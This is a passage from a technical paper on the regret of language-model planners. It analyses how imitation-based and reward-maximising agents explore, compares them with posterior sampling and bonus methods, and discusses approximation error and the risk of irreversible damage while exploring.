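The imitator also makes mistakes in the other environments, where the safe subgoal is the right choice. In zᵢ, each try of the risky subgoal loses 0.5 − pᵢ on average. The first time it pays nothing, the imitator can rule out z₁ and never tries it again. Until then it keeps trying now and then, and the expected number of tries is 1/(1 − pᵢ). Its total expected regret in zᵢ therefore approaches

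(0.5 − pᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ) = i/(N + i)

This is never more than 0.5. Conveniently, i/(N + i) and the matching term N/(N + i) in the sum for z₁ add up to exactly 1. There are N − 1 such pairs, so the regrets in all N environments add up to N − 1. Dividing by N gives the average over the uniform prior:

BayesReg = 1 − 1/N in the limit of many episodes

So the Bayesian regret stays below 1 however long the run and however many environments there are. At T = N = 1,000, the imitator's regret is about 412 in z₁ but less than 1 on average, because it loses very little in the other 999 environments.

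This removes the apparent conflict with a more favourable theorem. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small transformer in much the same way as the model's Planner. They gave it a record of interactions with an unknown task and a state, and had it predict the optimal action. They call the result a decision-pretrained transformer, and they proved that a version of it has Bayesian regret of order

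√T · H^(3/2) · S · √A

up to logarithms, for T episodes of H steps in environments with S states and A actions. No one adds an exploration rule to this agent. It only needs to draw its actions from the predicted probabilities.

The proof shows that imitating informed experts in this way is the same as posterior sampling, and then applies the known bound for that method. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) likewise treats the pretrained transformer as an implicit posterior sampler. In the hard example, drawing an environment and taking its expert's choice selects the risky subgoal with probability 1/N in the first episode, the same probability as under the BAIL formula.

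The hard example comes from a result about posterior sampling. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2021) used two actions and N candidate reward models, only one of which favours the uncertain action. The lower bound on regret is the same, 0.5 · T · (1 − 1/N)^T, which is linear in T when T = N. Other algorithms guarantee worst-case regret of order √(T log N) with two actions, so this linear loss is avoidable. Zhang concluded that standard posterior sampling does not try new actions aggressively enough and proposed a variant that favours optimistic models.

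Lee and colleagues' bound also has a version for agents deployed in a different mix of environments from the one used in pretraining. If no environment is more than C times as likely in deployment as in pretraining, the bound grows by a factor of C. If pretraining covered N environments equally and the agent is then always deployed in z₁, that environment is N times as likely as before, so C = N and the bound is of order N√T. When N = T, this is weaker than the trivial limit of 0.5T, so the theorem does not rule out the linear regret in the hard example.

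Which figure matters depends on how the environment is selected. A company that deploys a planner in a thousand homes similar to those in the training data should care about the average. An agent that works for years in one unusual home gains nothing from good performance in the other 999. He et al. focus on regret in the individual environment, but they defend one of their later assumptions by arguing that planning for environments with a negligible prior probability is unnecessary. At N = T, the environment that causes the linear regret has a prior probability of only 1/T.

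A good reply to this objection is that the prior comes from the language model's training data, and an environment can be rare in text but common in practice. For example, the risky subgoal might be using a new website feature that most users now need but few documents mention. An imitator would be slow to try it, regardless of how often it works.

Both theorems assume that the model fits its training data exactly. If the fit has small errors, Bayesian and worst-case regret may again behave differently. *Distilled Thompson Sampling* (2020) trains a policy to imitate posterior sampling and proves, for a class of bandit problems, that the Bayesian regret rises by no more than the sum of the imitation errors. For the worst case, it only conjectures that even small initial errors can compound linearly over time.

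### One draw per step or one per episode

BAIL and posterior sampling are the same in the hard example because each episode contains a single decision. In longer episodes, posterior sampling keeps one sampled environment for the whole episode, while a BAIL planner reapplies its formula at every step, which amounts to sampling a new environment each time.

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end, and each episode lasts ten steps. A prize is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and it stays there in every episode. The agent sees nothing along the way. An expert walks straight to the prize. An agent using posterior sampling picks an end at random in the first episode and walks there. It then knows where the prize is, so it loses half a prize in total on average.

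A BAIL planner chooses left or right with equal probability at each step. It reaches an end only if all ten choices agree, which happens in one episode out of 512. On average, it spends 511 episodes in the middle of the corridor before it learns anything. The expected loss is still constant because the corridor has a fixed length, but the loss doubles with each extra step on either side.

Deep exploration is the ability to carry out a long, consistent plan to gain information. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) attributes this ability to following a sampled policy until the task is complete, and notes that keeping a policy for a suitable interval has proved more data-efficient than resampling at every step.

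Lee and colleagues get the same consistency from a transformer by changing its training. Besides the record of earlier episodes, the model receives a list of states with the optimal action in each. During deployment, the program fills this list with the states of the current episode and the model's own actions. Suppose the model's first step in the corridor is to the left. The list now gives "left" as the optimal action, which is true only if the prize is on the left, so the model acts as if the prize is there and continues left until the episode ends.

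Their equivalence theorem, and therefore the square-root bound, applies to this modified version. In their experiments with longer tasks, they used the simpler version, which draws each action separately, as a convenient approximation. One of these tasks was Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid with a hidden goal, where the agent had 100 steps per episode and earned a reward only at the goal. On 20 goals not seen in training, the transformer solved the task faster on average than a model that had learned to imitate the progress of another learning algorithm. So redrawing at each step is not always as harmful as it is in the corridor. An agent that wanders around a small room for 100 steps has a fair chance of finding the goal anyway.

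He et al. do not modify their training data in this way. Their Planner's prompt includes its earlier subgoals, but the Planner treats them as choices that a behaviour policy made without information about z, so they give no reason to keep following them.

### When the record comes from experts too

Treating past choices as uninformed is a drawback within an episode but essential across episodes. If experts had also produced the records in the training data, each document would show an expert acting throughout. Such data would arguably be closer to ordinary text, where the person who wrote one step of a set of instructions usually wrote the previous steps too.

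A model trained on such documents would learn that past subgoals are evidence about the environment. In the hard example, an expert in z₁ never picks the safe subgoal. Once the prompt contains a single safe choice, the model can rule out z₁, even though it made that choice itself without evidence about the environment. It then picks the safe subgoal in every later step.

In z₁, this happens unless the very first choice is the risky one, so the expected regret is

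0.5 · T · (1 − 1/N)

For N = 100 and T = 1,000, the regret is 495, compared with 68 for the BAIL planner. More importantly, the regret is linear in T whenever the number of environments is fixed and at least two, so the growing list in Proposition 4.3 is no longer necessary.

Lee and colleagues rule this case out with an assumption they call compliance, which requires that the actions in the training records depend only on what the record already shows. Under this assumption, the trained model is the same whether a random policy or a skilled learner produced the records, as long as the records cover the same possibilities.

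They also tested what happens when the assumption fails. In one experiment they mixed expert choices into the records for a bandit problem with five actions. On fixed sets of past data, the resulting model behaved like a pessimistic rule that subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of any action with few tries, whereas an optimistic rule would add a bonus. Pessimism is sensible when the data is fixed and leans towards good actions, but an agent that is still collecting data would avoid the actions it knows least about.

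Their main model, trained on compliant records, explored well in the same kind of problem, with noisy rewards and a mean reward between 0 and 1 for each action. Over 500 rounds, its regret matched that of an optimistic algorithm and of posterior sampling, although its training objective had no exploration term.

### What informed experts never do

An imitator has another weakness, regardless of the number of environments. The BAIL formula assigns probability zero to any subgoal that no expert would choose. Experts who already know everything relevant have no reason to look for information, so they never demonstrate how to find it.

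*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) made this point about imitation learning before the theory of LLM planners existed. In its Poisoned Doors example, the expert knows which door has a reward of 2 behind it and opens it immediately. A student that doesn't know the right door can only learn the expert's behaviour averaged over all the possibilities. The paper shows that this holds in general when a teacher has private information that the student lacks, and calls the resulting difference between their policies the imitation gap.

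Suppose there are two doors and the prize, worth 1, moves to a random one before each episode. The agent can knock, which reveals where the prize is but reduces its reward by 0.1. An expert who always knows the right door earns 1 and never knocks. The imitator also never knocks, so it opens a door at random and earns 0.5 on average. An agent that knocks first earns 0.9. The imitator therefore loses an average of 0.4 in every episode compared with the best policy available to it, and experience does not help because the prize keeps moving.

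This example gives linear regret with only two possibilities. It falls outside the model of He and colleagues, whose experts know the latent environment but not the hidden part of the current state. If the prize moved in every episode, its position would be part of the hidden state, so their experts would have to knock, and a planner that copied them would knock too. If the prize stayed behind the same door, the experts would know where it was, but the imitator would find out after opening one door.

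In practice, it therefore matters what the writers of the training text knew. A troubleshooting guide by someone who had to find the fault includes the tests that led to it, whereas a summary by someone who already knew the fault may go straight to the repair. A model trained mostly on such summaries would learn to repair faults well but diagnose them poorly.

One response is to use demonstrations as evidence and let a planner choose the actions. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) infers a distribution over rewards from the demonstrations instead of copying the expert's policy. The agent then uses Bayes-adaptive planning, which takes into account what it could still learn. In the door example, such an agent could work out that knocking is worthwhile even though no expert ever did it. However, full Bayes-adaptive planning requires heavy computation.

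### The same task for a planner that maximises predicted reward

It is tempting to conclude from Proposition 4.3 that the language model should forecast outcomes and leave the decision to a planner like RAFA's. In the hard example this makes things worse. The planner compares the safe subgoal's certain 0.5 with the average forecast for the risky one. Under the uniform prior, that average is

(1 + Σ pᵢ) / N = 1/4 + 1/(4N) + 1/(2N²)

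This is exactly 0.5 (a tie) for two environments, about 0.39 for three, and about 0.25 for 100. With three or more environments, the planner therefore picks the safe subgoal, learns nothing, and makes the same comparison in the next episode.

In z₁ it loses 0.5 in every episode. Its Bayesian regret is 0.5T/N, because z₁ has probability 1/N and the safe choice is correct everywhere else. This is linear in T for any fixed N. With 100 environments, it passes 1 after 200 episodes, a level the imitator's Bayesian regret never reaches.

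The imitator does better only because it chooses at random. If the program always took the model's most probable answer, as many applications do to make results repeatable, a BAIL planner would also pick the safe subgoal every time and have the same linear regret as the forecasting planner. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the transformer likewise takes the most probable action when it works from a fixed set of data, but samples from its predicted probabilities when it has to learn as it goes.

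To see how this fits with RAFA's square-root bound, we first have to turn the example into a continuing task, since RAFA never resets. Let the states s₁, s₂ and s₃ have rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, respectively. From any state, the safe subgoal leads to s₁, and the risky one leads to s₂ or s₃ with the same probabilities as before. The agent starts in s₁.

With three or more environments, an exact planner that uses the averaged model stays in s₁ forever. Its forecast error at its own action, the safe subgoal, is zero because all the environments agree about that subgoal. In z₁, however, the optimal policy takes the risky subgoal, where the averaged model is wrong. With γ = 0.9 and 100 environments, the model underestimates the discounted value of the next state by about 0.67.

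The concentrability coefficient κ compares these two errors as a ratio, with the error at the agent's own action in the denominator. Since z₁ has positive probability and its ratio is 0.67² divided by zero, the average ratio is infinite. The other assumptions are met. The forecasts are exactly Bayesian, the planner makes no error, and the regularity condition holds because the agent's beliefs never change.

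Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore gives no bound for this task. In z₁, always taking the risky subgoal is worth 9.5 from the agent's state, while staying put is worth 5. RAFA's regret there grows by 4.5 per step. Averaged over 100 equally likely environments, it still grows by 0.045 per step.

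## Proofs that adding exploration restores sublinear regret

In the hard example, a planner that maximises predicted reward never tries the risky subgoal, and an imitator tries it too rarely. He et al. fix the imitator by adding occasional episodes of deliberate exploration. Liu et al. instead change RAFA's forecasts, either by adding a bonus for information or by sampling an environment. They state regret bounds that no longer contain the concentrability coefficient κ.

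### Exploring in a random share of episodes

At the start of each episode, the planner of He and colleagues randomly chooses what to follow until the episode ends. It chooses a separate exploration policy with probability ε, and the language model's proposals otherwise. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the two branches, but the proof uses this version.) All results go into the prompt, so the language model also learns from the exploratory episodes.

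The exploration policy may choose subgoals at random or follow some plan. It only has to produce different results in different environments, and the separation η measures how different they are. For two environments, let P and P′ be the probabilities of each possible record of one exploratory episode. Their squared Hellinger distance is

D²(P, P′) = 1 − Σ √( P(record) · P′(record) ), summed over all possible records

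The distance is 0 if the two environments always look alike and 1 if a single episode is sure to distinguish them. The theorem requires a distance of at least η between every pair of environments. It also requires prior coverage: no environment can be more than c times as probable as another under the prior. Finally, the run must have no more episodes than a record in the pretraining data.

Under these assumptions and the perfect setting, Theorem 4.6 bounds the regret in every single environment. With N candidate environments and T episodes of H steps, the regret is at most of order

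H^(3/2) · √( (T/η) · log(c · N · √T) )

up to further logarithmic factors. The rate comes from balancing two costs. An exploratory episode can lose at most H, and there are about εT of them, so exploration costs at most HTε.

The other cost arises in the remaining episodes, while the posterior still gives some weight to wrong environments. The proof shows that after n exploratory episodes, this weight is very likely at most a logarithmic factor divided by ηn. By episode t, n is about εt. Since a BAIL planner redraws at every step, its chance of departing from the right expert at least once in an episode is up to H times the weight, and a departure costs at most H. The loss in episode t is therefore of order H²/(ηεt). Summed over all episodes, this gives H²/(ηε), again up to logarithms. The total is

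HTε + H²/(ηε)

The two terms are equal at ε = √(H/(Tη)), where each is H^(3/2) · √(T/η).

The bound depends on the prior only through a logarithm. For an environment with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the logarithm under the square root increases by only about 7, whereas a bound converted from Bayesian regret would grow 1,000-fold.

The required exploration can still be large. With 100 equally likely environments, ten steps per episode and η = 0.1, the paper's formula for ε gives about 0.30 for a run of 10,000 episodes, or some 3,000 exploratory episodes. For runs shorter than about 800 episodes, the formula gives a value above 1, which is not a valid probability.

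A planner could manage with much less. The theorem's square root of T comes from keeping ε constant for the whole run, long after the planner has identified its environment. The expected weight of the wrong environments in fact shrinks exponentially, and is at most N√c · (1 − η)ⁿ after n exploratory episodes. Suppose the planner explores in the first log(N√c · HT)/η episodes and then always follows the language model. Its regret is at most

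H · log(N√c · HT)/η + H

which grows only with the logarithm of T. In the example, this takes about 160 exploratory episodes instead of 3,000. Both schedules, however, require the designer to know η in advance, and nobody can calculate it for a real home or website.

### The language model as a simulator

He et al. prove a similar result for a planner that uses the language model to generate observations instead of subgoals. Before acting, the planner uses the model to simulate many episodes with random subgoals. It then computes the best policy for this simulated environment, using a user-supplied reward function. As before, it explores with probability ε.

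Their Corollary B.3 gives regret of order H√(T/η) up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for pretraining errors. This is smaller than the imitator's bound by a factor of √H, because a planner that chooses one policy for the whole episode does not risk a bad draw at every step. But the model must predict well for any sequence of subgoals the planner might consider, so its pretraining data must cover more situations.

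The imagined episodes also differ from RAFA's forecasts in that each imagined observation goes back into the prompt, and later observations are consistent with it. In the earlier lever example, this simulator would correctly give three successes in a row a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/8. It can therefore show that a test is worthwhile if the result is useful within the same episode. It does not account for the value of information that would help only in later episodes, so the hard example still requires exploratory episodes.

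### How much the environments must differ

As stated, Theorem 4.6 gives no useful regret bound for the hard example that motivates it. Suppose the exploration policy picks each subgoal half the time. Neighbouring environments among z₂ to z_N reward the risky subgoal with probabilities that differ by only 1/(2N), so η is about 1/(16N²) and the factor √(T/η) is about 4N√T. When N = T, this far exceeds the maximum possible regret.

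The proof needs less than the theorem assumes, because it compares only the true environment with each of the others. In z₁ the risky subgoal always pays, while elsewhere it pays less than half the time. The squared distance between z₁ and any other environment is therefore at least

½ · (1 − √½) ≈ 0.146

With this number in place of η, the bound for z₁ is of order √T up to logarithms, even when N = T.

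The same reasoning applies to the other environments, although He and colleagues do not extend it to them. Weight on a wrong environment does no harm if the expert for that environment chooses the same subgoal as the expert for the true one. The experts for z₂ to z_N all choose the safe subgoal, so a planner in any of these environments only needs to rule out z₁. In general, exploration only has to distinguish between environments whose experts choose different subgoals.

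For N = T = 1,000, a separation of 0.146 gives an exploration rate of about 0.27. This lowers the expected regret in z₁ from 412 to about 81, and most of the remaining regret comes from exploring after the planner has identified z₁. In the other environments, exploration loses reward by trying the risky subgoal. Because z₁ is improbable, these losses outweigh the gain, and regret averaged over the prior rises from less than 1 to about 33.

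The theorem also takes a good exploration policy as given, and finding one may be the hardest part of the task. Suppose the environments differ only in what happens after 20 correct binary choices in a row. Random exploration gets that far in one episode out of 1,048,576, so η is at most about one in a million. Even without the logarithms, the bound is then larger than the trivial limit HT until the run exceeds 20 million episodes. An exploration policy that already included the correct sequence could have a separation close to 1.

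Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, derive the difficulty from the environment itself. They study the ordinary kind of ε-greedy agent, which randomises single steps. Their "myopic exploration gap" is

α = (improvement offered by a better policy) / √(exploration radius)

where the radius grows as it becomes rarer for random deviations to reach the situations that would reveal the improvement. They choose the better policy that makes α largest. The number of episodes an agent spends on bad policies is at most of order 1/α², apart from factors for the size of the problem, and they prove that this dependence on α is unavoidable.

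In one of their examples, an agent on a grid has 13 steps, exactly enough to reach a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, the agent may have to find the whole route by chance. With four directions and ε = 0.1, the probability of a particular series of 13 random moves is less than 1 in 10²⁰. If there is also a small reward every three steps along the route, the agent needs only three correct moves to find the next one, which happen by chance about once in 64,000 attempts. But if the small rewards lead away from the goal, the agent learns to follow them and does as badly as it would without them.

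The general regret rate of Dann and colleagues is also worse than √T. It is T^(2/3) for problems with a single decision per episode, the same rate Foster and Rakhlin give for bandits, and T^((H+1)/(H+2)) in the worst case. Theorem 4.6 gives a √T rate because it keeps η fixed while T grows.

Suppose instead that the average rewards of two subgoals differ by a small amount Δ. Each mistake then adds Δ to the regret, and the separation is of order Δ². The total regret is about Tε + 1/(Δε), which is 2√(T/Δ) at the best ε. It also cannot exceed ΔT. These two bounds are of the same order when Δ is about T^(−1/3), and the regret is then of order T^(2/3).

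### A bonus for information

RAFA's optimistic version leaves no choice to a coin. When it plans, it adds a bonus to the predicted reward of each action:

bonus(s, a) = √2 · L · √I(s, a | D)

Here I(s, a | D) is the information gain, given the buffer D at the last refresh. In the proof for the base algorithm, the same expression limits the typical forecast error, so the bonus is meant to offset forecasts that are too low. Theorem 5.8 of Liu and colleagues gives the earlier bound without the factor κ + 1. The bonuses make the agent overestimate its own plans, but the information budget G that already limits its forecast errors also limits the bonuses' total.

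The bonus works well in z₁ of the hard example. In the continuing version with 100 environments and γ = 0.9, the first use of the risky subgoal has an information gain of about 0.076, which makes the bonus about 4.3 when L = 11. The risky subgoal's discounted forecast is only 0.22 lower than the safe one's, so the agent takes the risky subgoal from the start and has no regret.

The agent does worse in the other environments because the bonus also rewards gathering useless information. After the first failure, the agent can rule out z₁, and nothing else it could learn would change the best choice. But it still gets a bonus for learning exactly how often the risky subgoal succeeds. If the true rate is 1/4, the agent tries the subgoal about 2,400 times before the bonus becomes too small to matter, and it loses roughly 600 in reward.

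In other tasks, the bonus can be too small. Suppose an agent can either do nothing and earn 0.5 per step, or enter a six-digit code. One of the million codes earns 1 every time and the others earn nothing. The information gain from entering any one code is about 0.000015, because the code is almost certainly wrong. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is about 0.06. Doing nothing looks better, so the agent never enters a code and loses 5 in discounted reward at every step.

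Theorem 5.8 can't be right for this task. The forecasts are exactly Bayesian, the planner makes no error, and the agent's beliefs never change, so the regularity condition holds. Since the agent learns nothing, G is zero and so is the bound. The bonus covers the error in a code's forecast on average over the environments, but in each environment the code that matters is the one whose forecast is most wrong.

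A correct general bound has to grow with the number of actions, as the bandit bound √(AT) does. The usual bandit bonus, which depends on how often the agent has tried an action, would send the agent through the untried codes. Theorem 5.8 is still a reasonable guide when there are few actions, but a language model can propose very many.

A language model does not directly provide the information gain either. A forecast of 50% could describe a fair coin, where another flip reveals nothing new, or a lever that either always works or never does. To tell them apart, a program could add an imagined success to the prompt and request the next forecast. A Bayesian model would stay at 50% for the coin and go to 100% for the lever. This takes extra model calls for every action considered. If the environment has no randomness, as in many text games, the entropy of the forecast is enough, provided the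 model's probabilities are accurate.

### Sampling an environment

RAFA's other exploratory version plans with one environment drawn from the posterior instead of the average over all of them. Liu and colleagues assume a mechanism that turns the memory buffer into such a draw. Under this assumption, their Theorem 5.10 gives the same regret bound as for the bonus version. This bound has no term for the number of actions, A, although the standard bound for posterior sampling in bandits, √(AT log A), does.

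They suggest the bootstrap as the mechanism, a statistical method that resamples a dataset at random with replacement. A program would draw entries from the buffer, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and put the resampled buffer in the prompt. The resulting forecasts vary from one draw to the next. With enough data, this variation resembles that of the posterior.

The bootstrap fails where an agent has little data, which is where it most needs to explore. In the hard example, an agent that has taken only the safe subgoal has no other results to resample. Each resampled prompt therefore leads to the same forecast of about 0.25 for the risky subgoal, and the agent never tries it. Although resampling can leave out a failure, it cannot produce a success that never happened. A true draw from the posterior would select z₁ one time in N, because the posterior reflects the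 prior as well as the data. Arumugam and Griffiths avoid the bootstrap by having a language model generate the sampled environment directly.

The algorithm also has to specify how long the agent keeps a draw, which the pseudocode leaves open. With 100 environments, the first draw favours the safe subgoal 99% of the time. If the agent keeps that draw until the next refresh, it learns nothing, so it never refreshes or draws again. Drawing at every step avoids this but brings back the indecision of the BAIL planner in the corridor. Redrawing at set intervals, as well as at refreshes, would be a sensible compromise.

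### When the best-looking action is enough

These methods all give up some reward, and some tasks don't need them. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when an agent can succeed without exploring on purpose. Their agent starts with some data and a finite list of models that includes the true one. In each round, it finds the model that best fits its data and takes the action that is best under that model.

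Regret depends on whether the list of candidate models contains a "decoy" for the true model. A decoy is another model whose best action is not actually the best but yields exactly the reward the decoy predicts. An agent that believes the decoy takes this action, sees the reward it expected, and has no reason to change its mind. If there is no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically with time. If there is one, then for some starting data the agent has a positive probability of getting stuck forever, so its expected regret is linear. This probability can be very small, in which case expected regret grows slowly. Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps per episode.

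In the hard example, all the other environments are decoys for z₁. The safe subgoal is the best one in each of them, and it gives a reward of 0.5 both there and in z₁. The same situation makes κ infinite in RAFA's theorem. A small change would remove the decoys. If the safe subgoal gave 0.6 in z₁ and 0.5 elsewhere, the agent could tell whether it was in z₁ by using that subgoal once.

Decoys are common in ordinary bandit problems. Slivkins and colleagues find them in almost all cases where the reward is a linear or polynomial function of the action, and where similar actions merely have similar rewards. A problem without decoys is easy enough that almost any sensible algorithm has sublinear regret.

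A greedy agent does better when the situation varies from round to round. In a linear contextual bandit, each action gets a new list of features every round, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. If the features vary enough, the agent sees every combination it needs to work out the weights, whichever actions it prefers. In principle, even tiny variations suffice. Slivkins and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Bastani and co-authors (2021) and others, in which random noise of size σ in the features gives the greedy agent regret of order √T/σ, so the guarantee is weaker when the features vary less.

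An LLM planner may benefit in the same way when its users give it different tasks. A household agent that fetches many different things will open most of the cupboards. This helps only if what it learns on one task carries over to others. In contextual problems where the agent can assume only that similar situations have similar rewards, decoys are again the common case. Variation also doesn't help the agent learn about a feature that no task requires, such as an unfamiliar website button that always has a known alternative.

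This is only an analogy, because the agent in these proofs commits to the best-fitting model, while a Bayesian language model averages over all of them. Still, before adding exploration, designers can usefully ask whether the agent would notice if its current plan were not the best one. If its ordinary work would reveal this, exploring mostly adds regret. Slivkins and colleagues also point out that exploration burdens the current user and mainly benefits later ones.

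### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Bounding the regret from exploration by HTε requires assuming that an exploratory episode loses at most H and that the next one starts afresh. These assumptions are reasonable in a text game, but if an agent deletes a customer's files while exploring, the files are still missing in the next episode.

If each exploratory episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent damage, an agent that explores at a constant rate will probably cause some. In the earlier example with 10,000 episodes, that agent explored in about 3,000 of them, and it would have only a 5% chance of avoiding damage in all of them. An agent that explored only in the first 160 episodes would have an 85% chance. The choice of schedule therefore matters much more here than when mistakes are temporary, where it affects only how fast regret grows.

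RAFA never resets, but its regret measure doesn't properly capture permanent damage either. Once the files are gone, their loss adds no further regret, as with the agent that locked itself out of the room. The optimistic bonus may even encourage such damage, because the action's outcome is uncertain and the agent would learn a lot from it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this problem is unavoidable for asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually perform as well as possible in any environment from a very broad class. To guarantee this, such an agent has to keep trying everything. They show that every conceivable event then eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it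 can no longer destroy itself.

The main theorem assumes that the agent is never guaranteed near-maximal reward forever, since an agent with that guarantee could safely stop exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an asymptotically optimal agent that, like RAFA with its bonus, is more inclined to explore the more it expects to learn.

LLM planners with a short list of candidate environments don't need such a broad guarantee. If the designer can rule out that an irreversible action is ever best, the exploration policy can omit it. The remaining actions must then be enough to distinguish the candidate environments. The guarantee is lost only in environments where the excluded action was necessary.

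Asking someone who knows is often a safer way to explore. Under Theorem 4.6, a question to the user is a subgoal like any other. If the user knows the answer and gives it truthfully, the separation is high and the question takes little of the user's time. An imitator of informed experts is unlikely to ask on its own, so the designer would have to include questions in the exploration policy. The agent would also have to recognise a dangerous action before taking it.

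## Tests of whether language models predict like a Bayesian

The regret bounds in the previous sections mostly assume a language model that reproduces Bayesian probabilities exactly, but a trained network only approximates them. Both groups of theorists find that the approximation adds regret that grows in proportion to time. Whether a real planner benefits from a square-root rate therefore depends on how large its errors are.

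### How much error the theorems allow

He and colleagues prove a second version of their exploration theorem for imperfectly trained models. Their Theorem 5.7 bounds the regret in every single environment by the square-root bound of Theorem 4.6 plus a term of order

H² · T · (pretraining error)

The pretraining error combines the language model's error in predicting its training records with the Reporter's error in describing what happened. This error is constant for given networks, so the term it adds to the regret grows linearly with T. That term stays within the square-root rate only if the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, which requires training a better model for each longer run.

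In the earlier example with ten steps per episode, η = 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, the square-root part of the bound is about 10,000, ignoring logarithms. A pretraining error of 0.01 adds another 10,000. In a run four times as long, the square-root part doubles and the pretraining-error part quadruples. Mistakes by the Reporter also raise the recommended exploration rate, because the planner needs more evidence when some descriptions are wrong.

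The pretraining error in the theorem can be far larger than the average error a developer would measure, because the theorem multiplies that average by coverage constants. For the language model, the constant is the largest factor by which any prompt can be more likely in use than in the training data. A prompt holds the whole history, so this factor grows very quickly as the history lengthens. If the behaviour policy in the training data chose between two subgoals by tossing a coin, any particular run of 100 choices has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. A planner that has settled on one subgoal produces the same run almost every time, so its coverage factor is about 10³⁰.

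He and colleagues correctly note that an exploratory behaviour policy and enough data make coverage achievable, but with a factor this large the bound is useless unless the average error is extremely small. The Reporter has a similar problem. Its training data must include every physical state with some minimum frequency, and the bound contains the reciprocal of that frequency. With a million possible states, the bound multiplies the Reporter's error by at least two million.

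The guarantee is also still limited to runs no longer than the training records. If each record contains 1,000 episodes, the planner has no guarantee in episode 1,001, so the guarantee for a given model doesn't extend to the long run, where growth rates would show. The proof also requires every possible next word to have a probability above some fixed positive minimum in every environment. A text game with deterministic replies violates this requirement, and so does the hard example, because the risky subgoal never fails in z₁.

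When posterior alignment holds only approximately, RAFA's bound gains the extra T/√N term mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues give its full form, up to a constant, as

ζ · L · √( log(M/δ) / N ) · T

where N is the number of independent training samples, M is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. (The derivation also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which the final line omits.) The number ζ plays the same role as the coverage factor. It limits how much more often a combination of buffer, state and action occurs in use than in pretraining, both for RAFA's own actions and for those of the optimal policy.

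A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has a log M of about 78 billion. Reducing the square root to 0.01 would take almost 800 trillion samples, each from a freshly drawn environment. Large networks learn from much less data than this calculation implies, so the formula is a poor guide to the error in a real model's forecasts, which can only be found by testing them.

### Why a small error can cost so much

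Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, studied bandit agents that sample from an approximation Q instead of the exact posterior P. They asked whether regret stays sublinear if the error never exceeds a small constant. In general it does not, and whether exploration helps depends on which kind of error is small. Two common measures are the Kullback–Leibler divergences

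KL(P, Q) = Σ P(z) · log( P(z) / Q(z) )

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(z) · log( Q(z) / P(z) )

KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) are both zero when P and Q agree. They belong to a family with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives KL(P, Q) and α = 0 gives KL(Q, P).

Suppose the exact posterior has become certain which action is best, but the approximation still gives a wrong action 10% probability. Then KL(P, Q) is log(1/0.9), or about 0.1, and the agent keeps taking the wrong action one time in ten. If each mistake adds 0.25 to the regret, as in the earlier two-action example, the total reaches 250 over 10,000 rounds, compared with a bound of 118 for exact posterior sampling. Phan and colleagues prove that for any α above 0, every positive error threshold allows linear regret of this kind. More exploration doesn't help here, because the agent already has the data it needs but fails to act on them consistently.

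A small KL(Q, P) rules out this mistake but allows the opposite one. In the hard example with 100 environments, the prior gives z₁ a probability of 1%. An imitator that rounds this to zero has a KL(Q, P) of only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. It never tries the risky subgoal, so it never gets evidence about z₁, and its error stays at 0.01. Its regret in z₁ grows by 0.5 per episode, while the exact imitator's levels off at about 68. The corresponding theorem covers any α below 1, for priors under which the wrong action's rewards give no evidence about which action is better.

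Forced exploration fixes this second mistake if α is at most 0. At round t, the agent picks a random action with probability pₜ, where pₜ must fall to zero but the sum of all the pₜ must be infinite, as it is for pₜ = 1/t. The theorem also requires regularity conditions on the rewards and the prior, which independent Gaussian priors with Gaussian rewards satisfy. Regret is then sublinear however large the constant error is, because the random picks eventually make the exact posterior certain, and an approximation with a bounded KL(Q, P) cannot keep much weight on actions whose exact posterior probability is near zero.

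In simulations with 50 actions and 3,000 rounds, an exploration rate of 50/t lowered the regret of two approximations that explored too little. In a two-action problem, forced exploration did not help an approximation that explored too much.

Language models fall on the less favourable side because next-word training minimises KL(P, Q), where P is the distribution of the training text. Low training loss therefore limits the kind of error that exploration can't repair. This fits with Theorem 5.7, whose linear term remains even though the planner explores. These are worst-case results. Phan and colleagues stress that an agent with a constant error may still have low regret, though a small error doesn't guarantee it.

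### Better forecasts are not yet a posterior

Liu and colleagues support their assumption with three demonstrations that language models estimate an environment better as they get more feedback. In the first, GPT-4 faced a bandit problem with 100 actions, one of which paid a reward equal to the index of the best action. The prompt contained data from other problems with the same informative action, and six examples were enough for the model to find the best action. In the second, Llama 2 7B had to infer a relation between words, such as country and capital, and its accuracy rose with the number of examples. In the third, GPT-3 predicted further values of a function from earlier ones, and its score was the probability it gave to the true values.

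These results show that the models learn from their prompts, as any planner of this kind must. But almost every sensible learning rule, Bayesian or not, gets more accurate with more data. For example, after seven heads in ten coin tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.67, and a learner that does the same calculation but counts each toss twice predicts 0.68. Both converge on the true rate with more tosses. However, after these ten tosses, the standard deviation of the Bayesian's estimate of that rate is 0.13, while the double counter's is 0.10.

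These two learners would have nearly the same accuracy curves but would explore differently, because posterior sampling and optimistic bonuses both depend on how uncertain the agent still is. None of the three demonstrations compares the model's uncertainty with that of an exact posterior.

### A test that needs no prior

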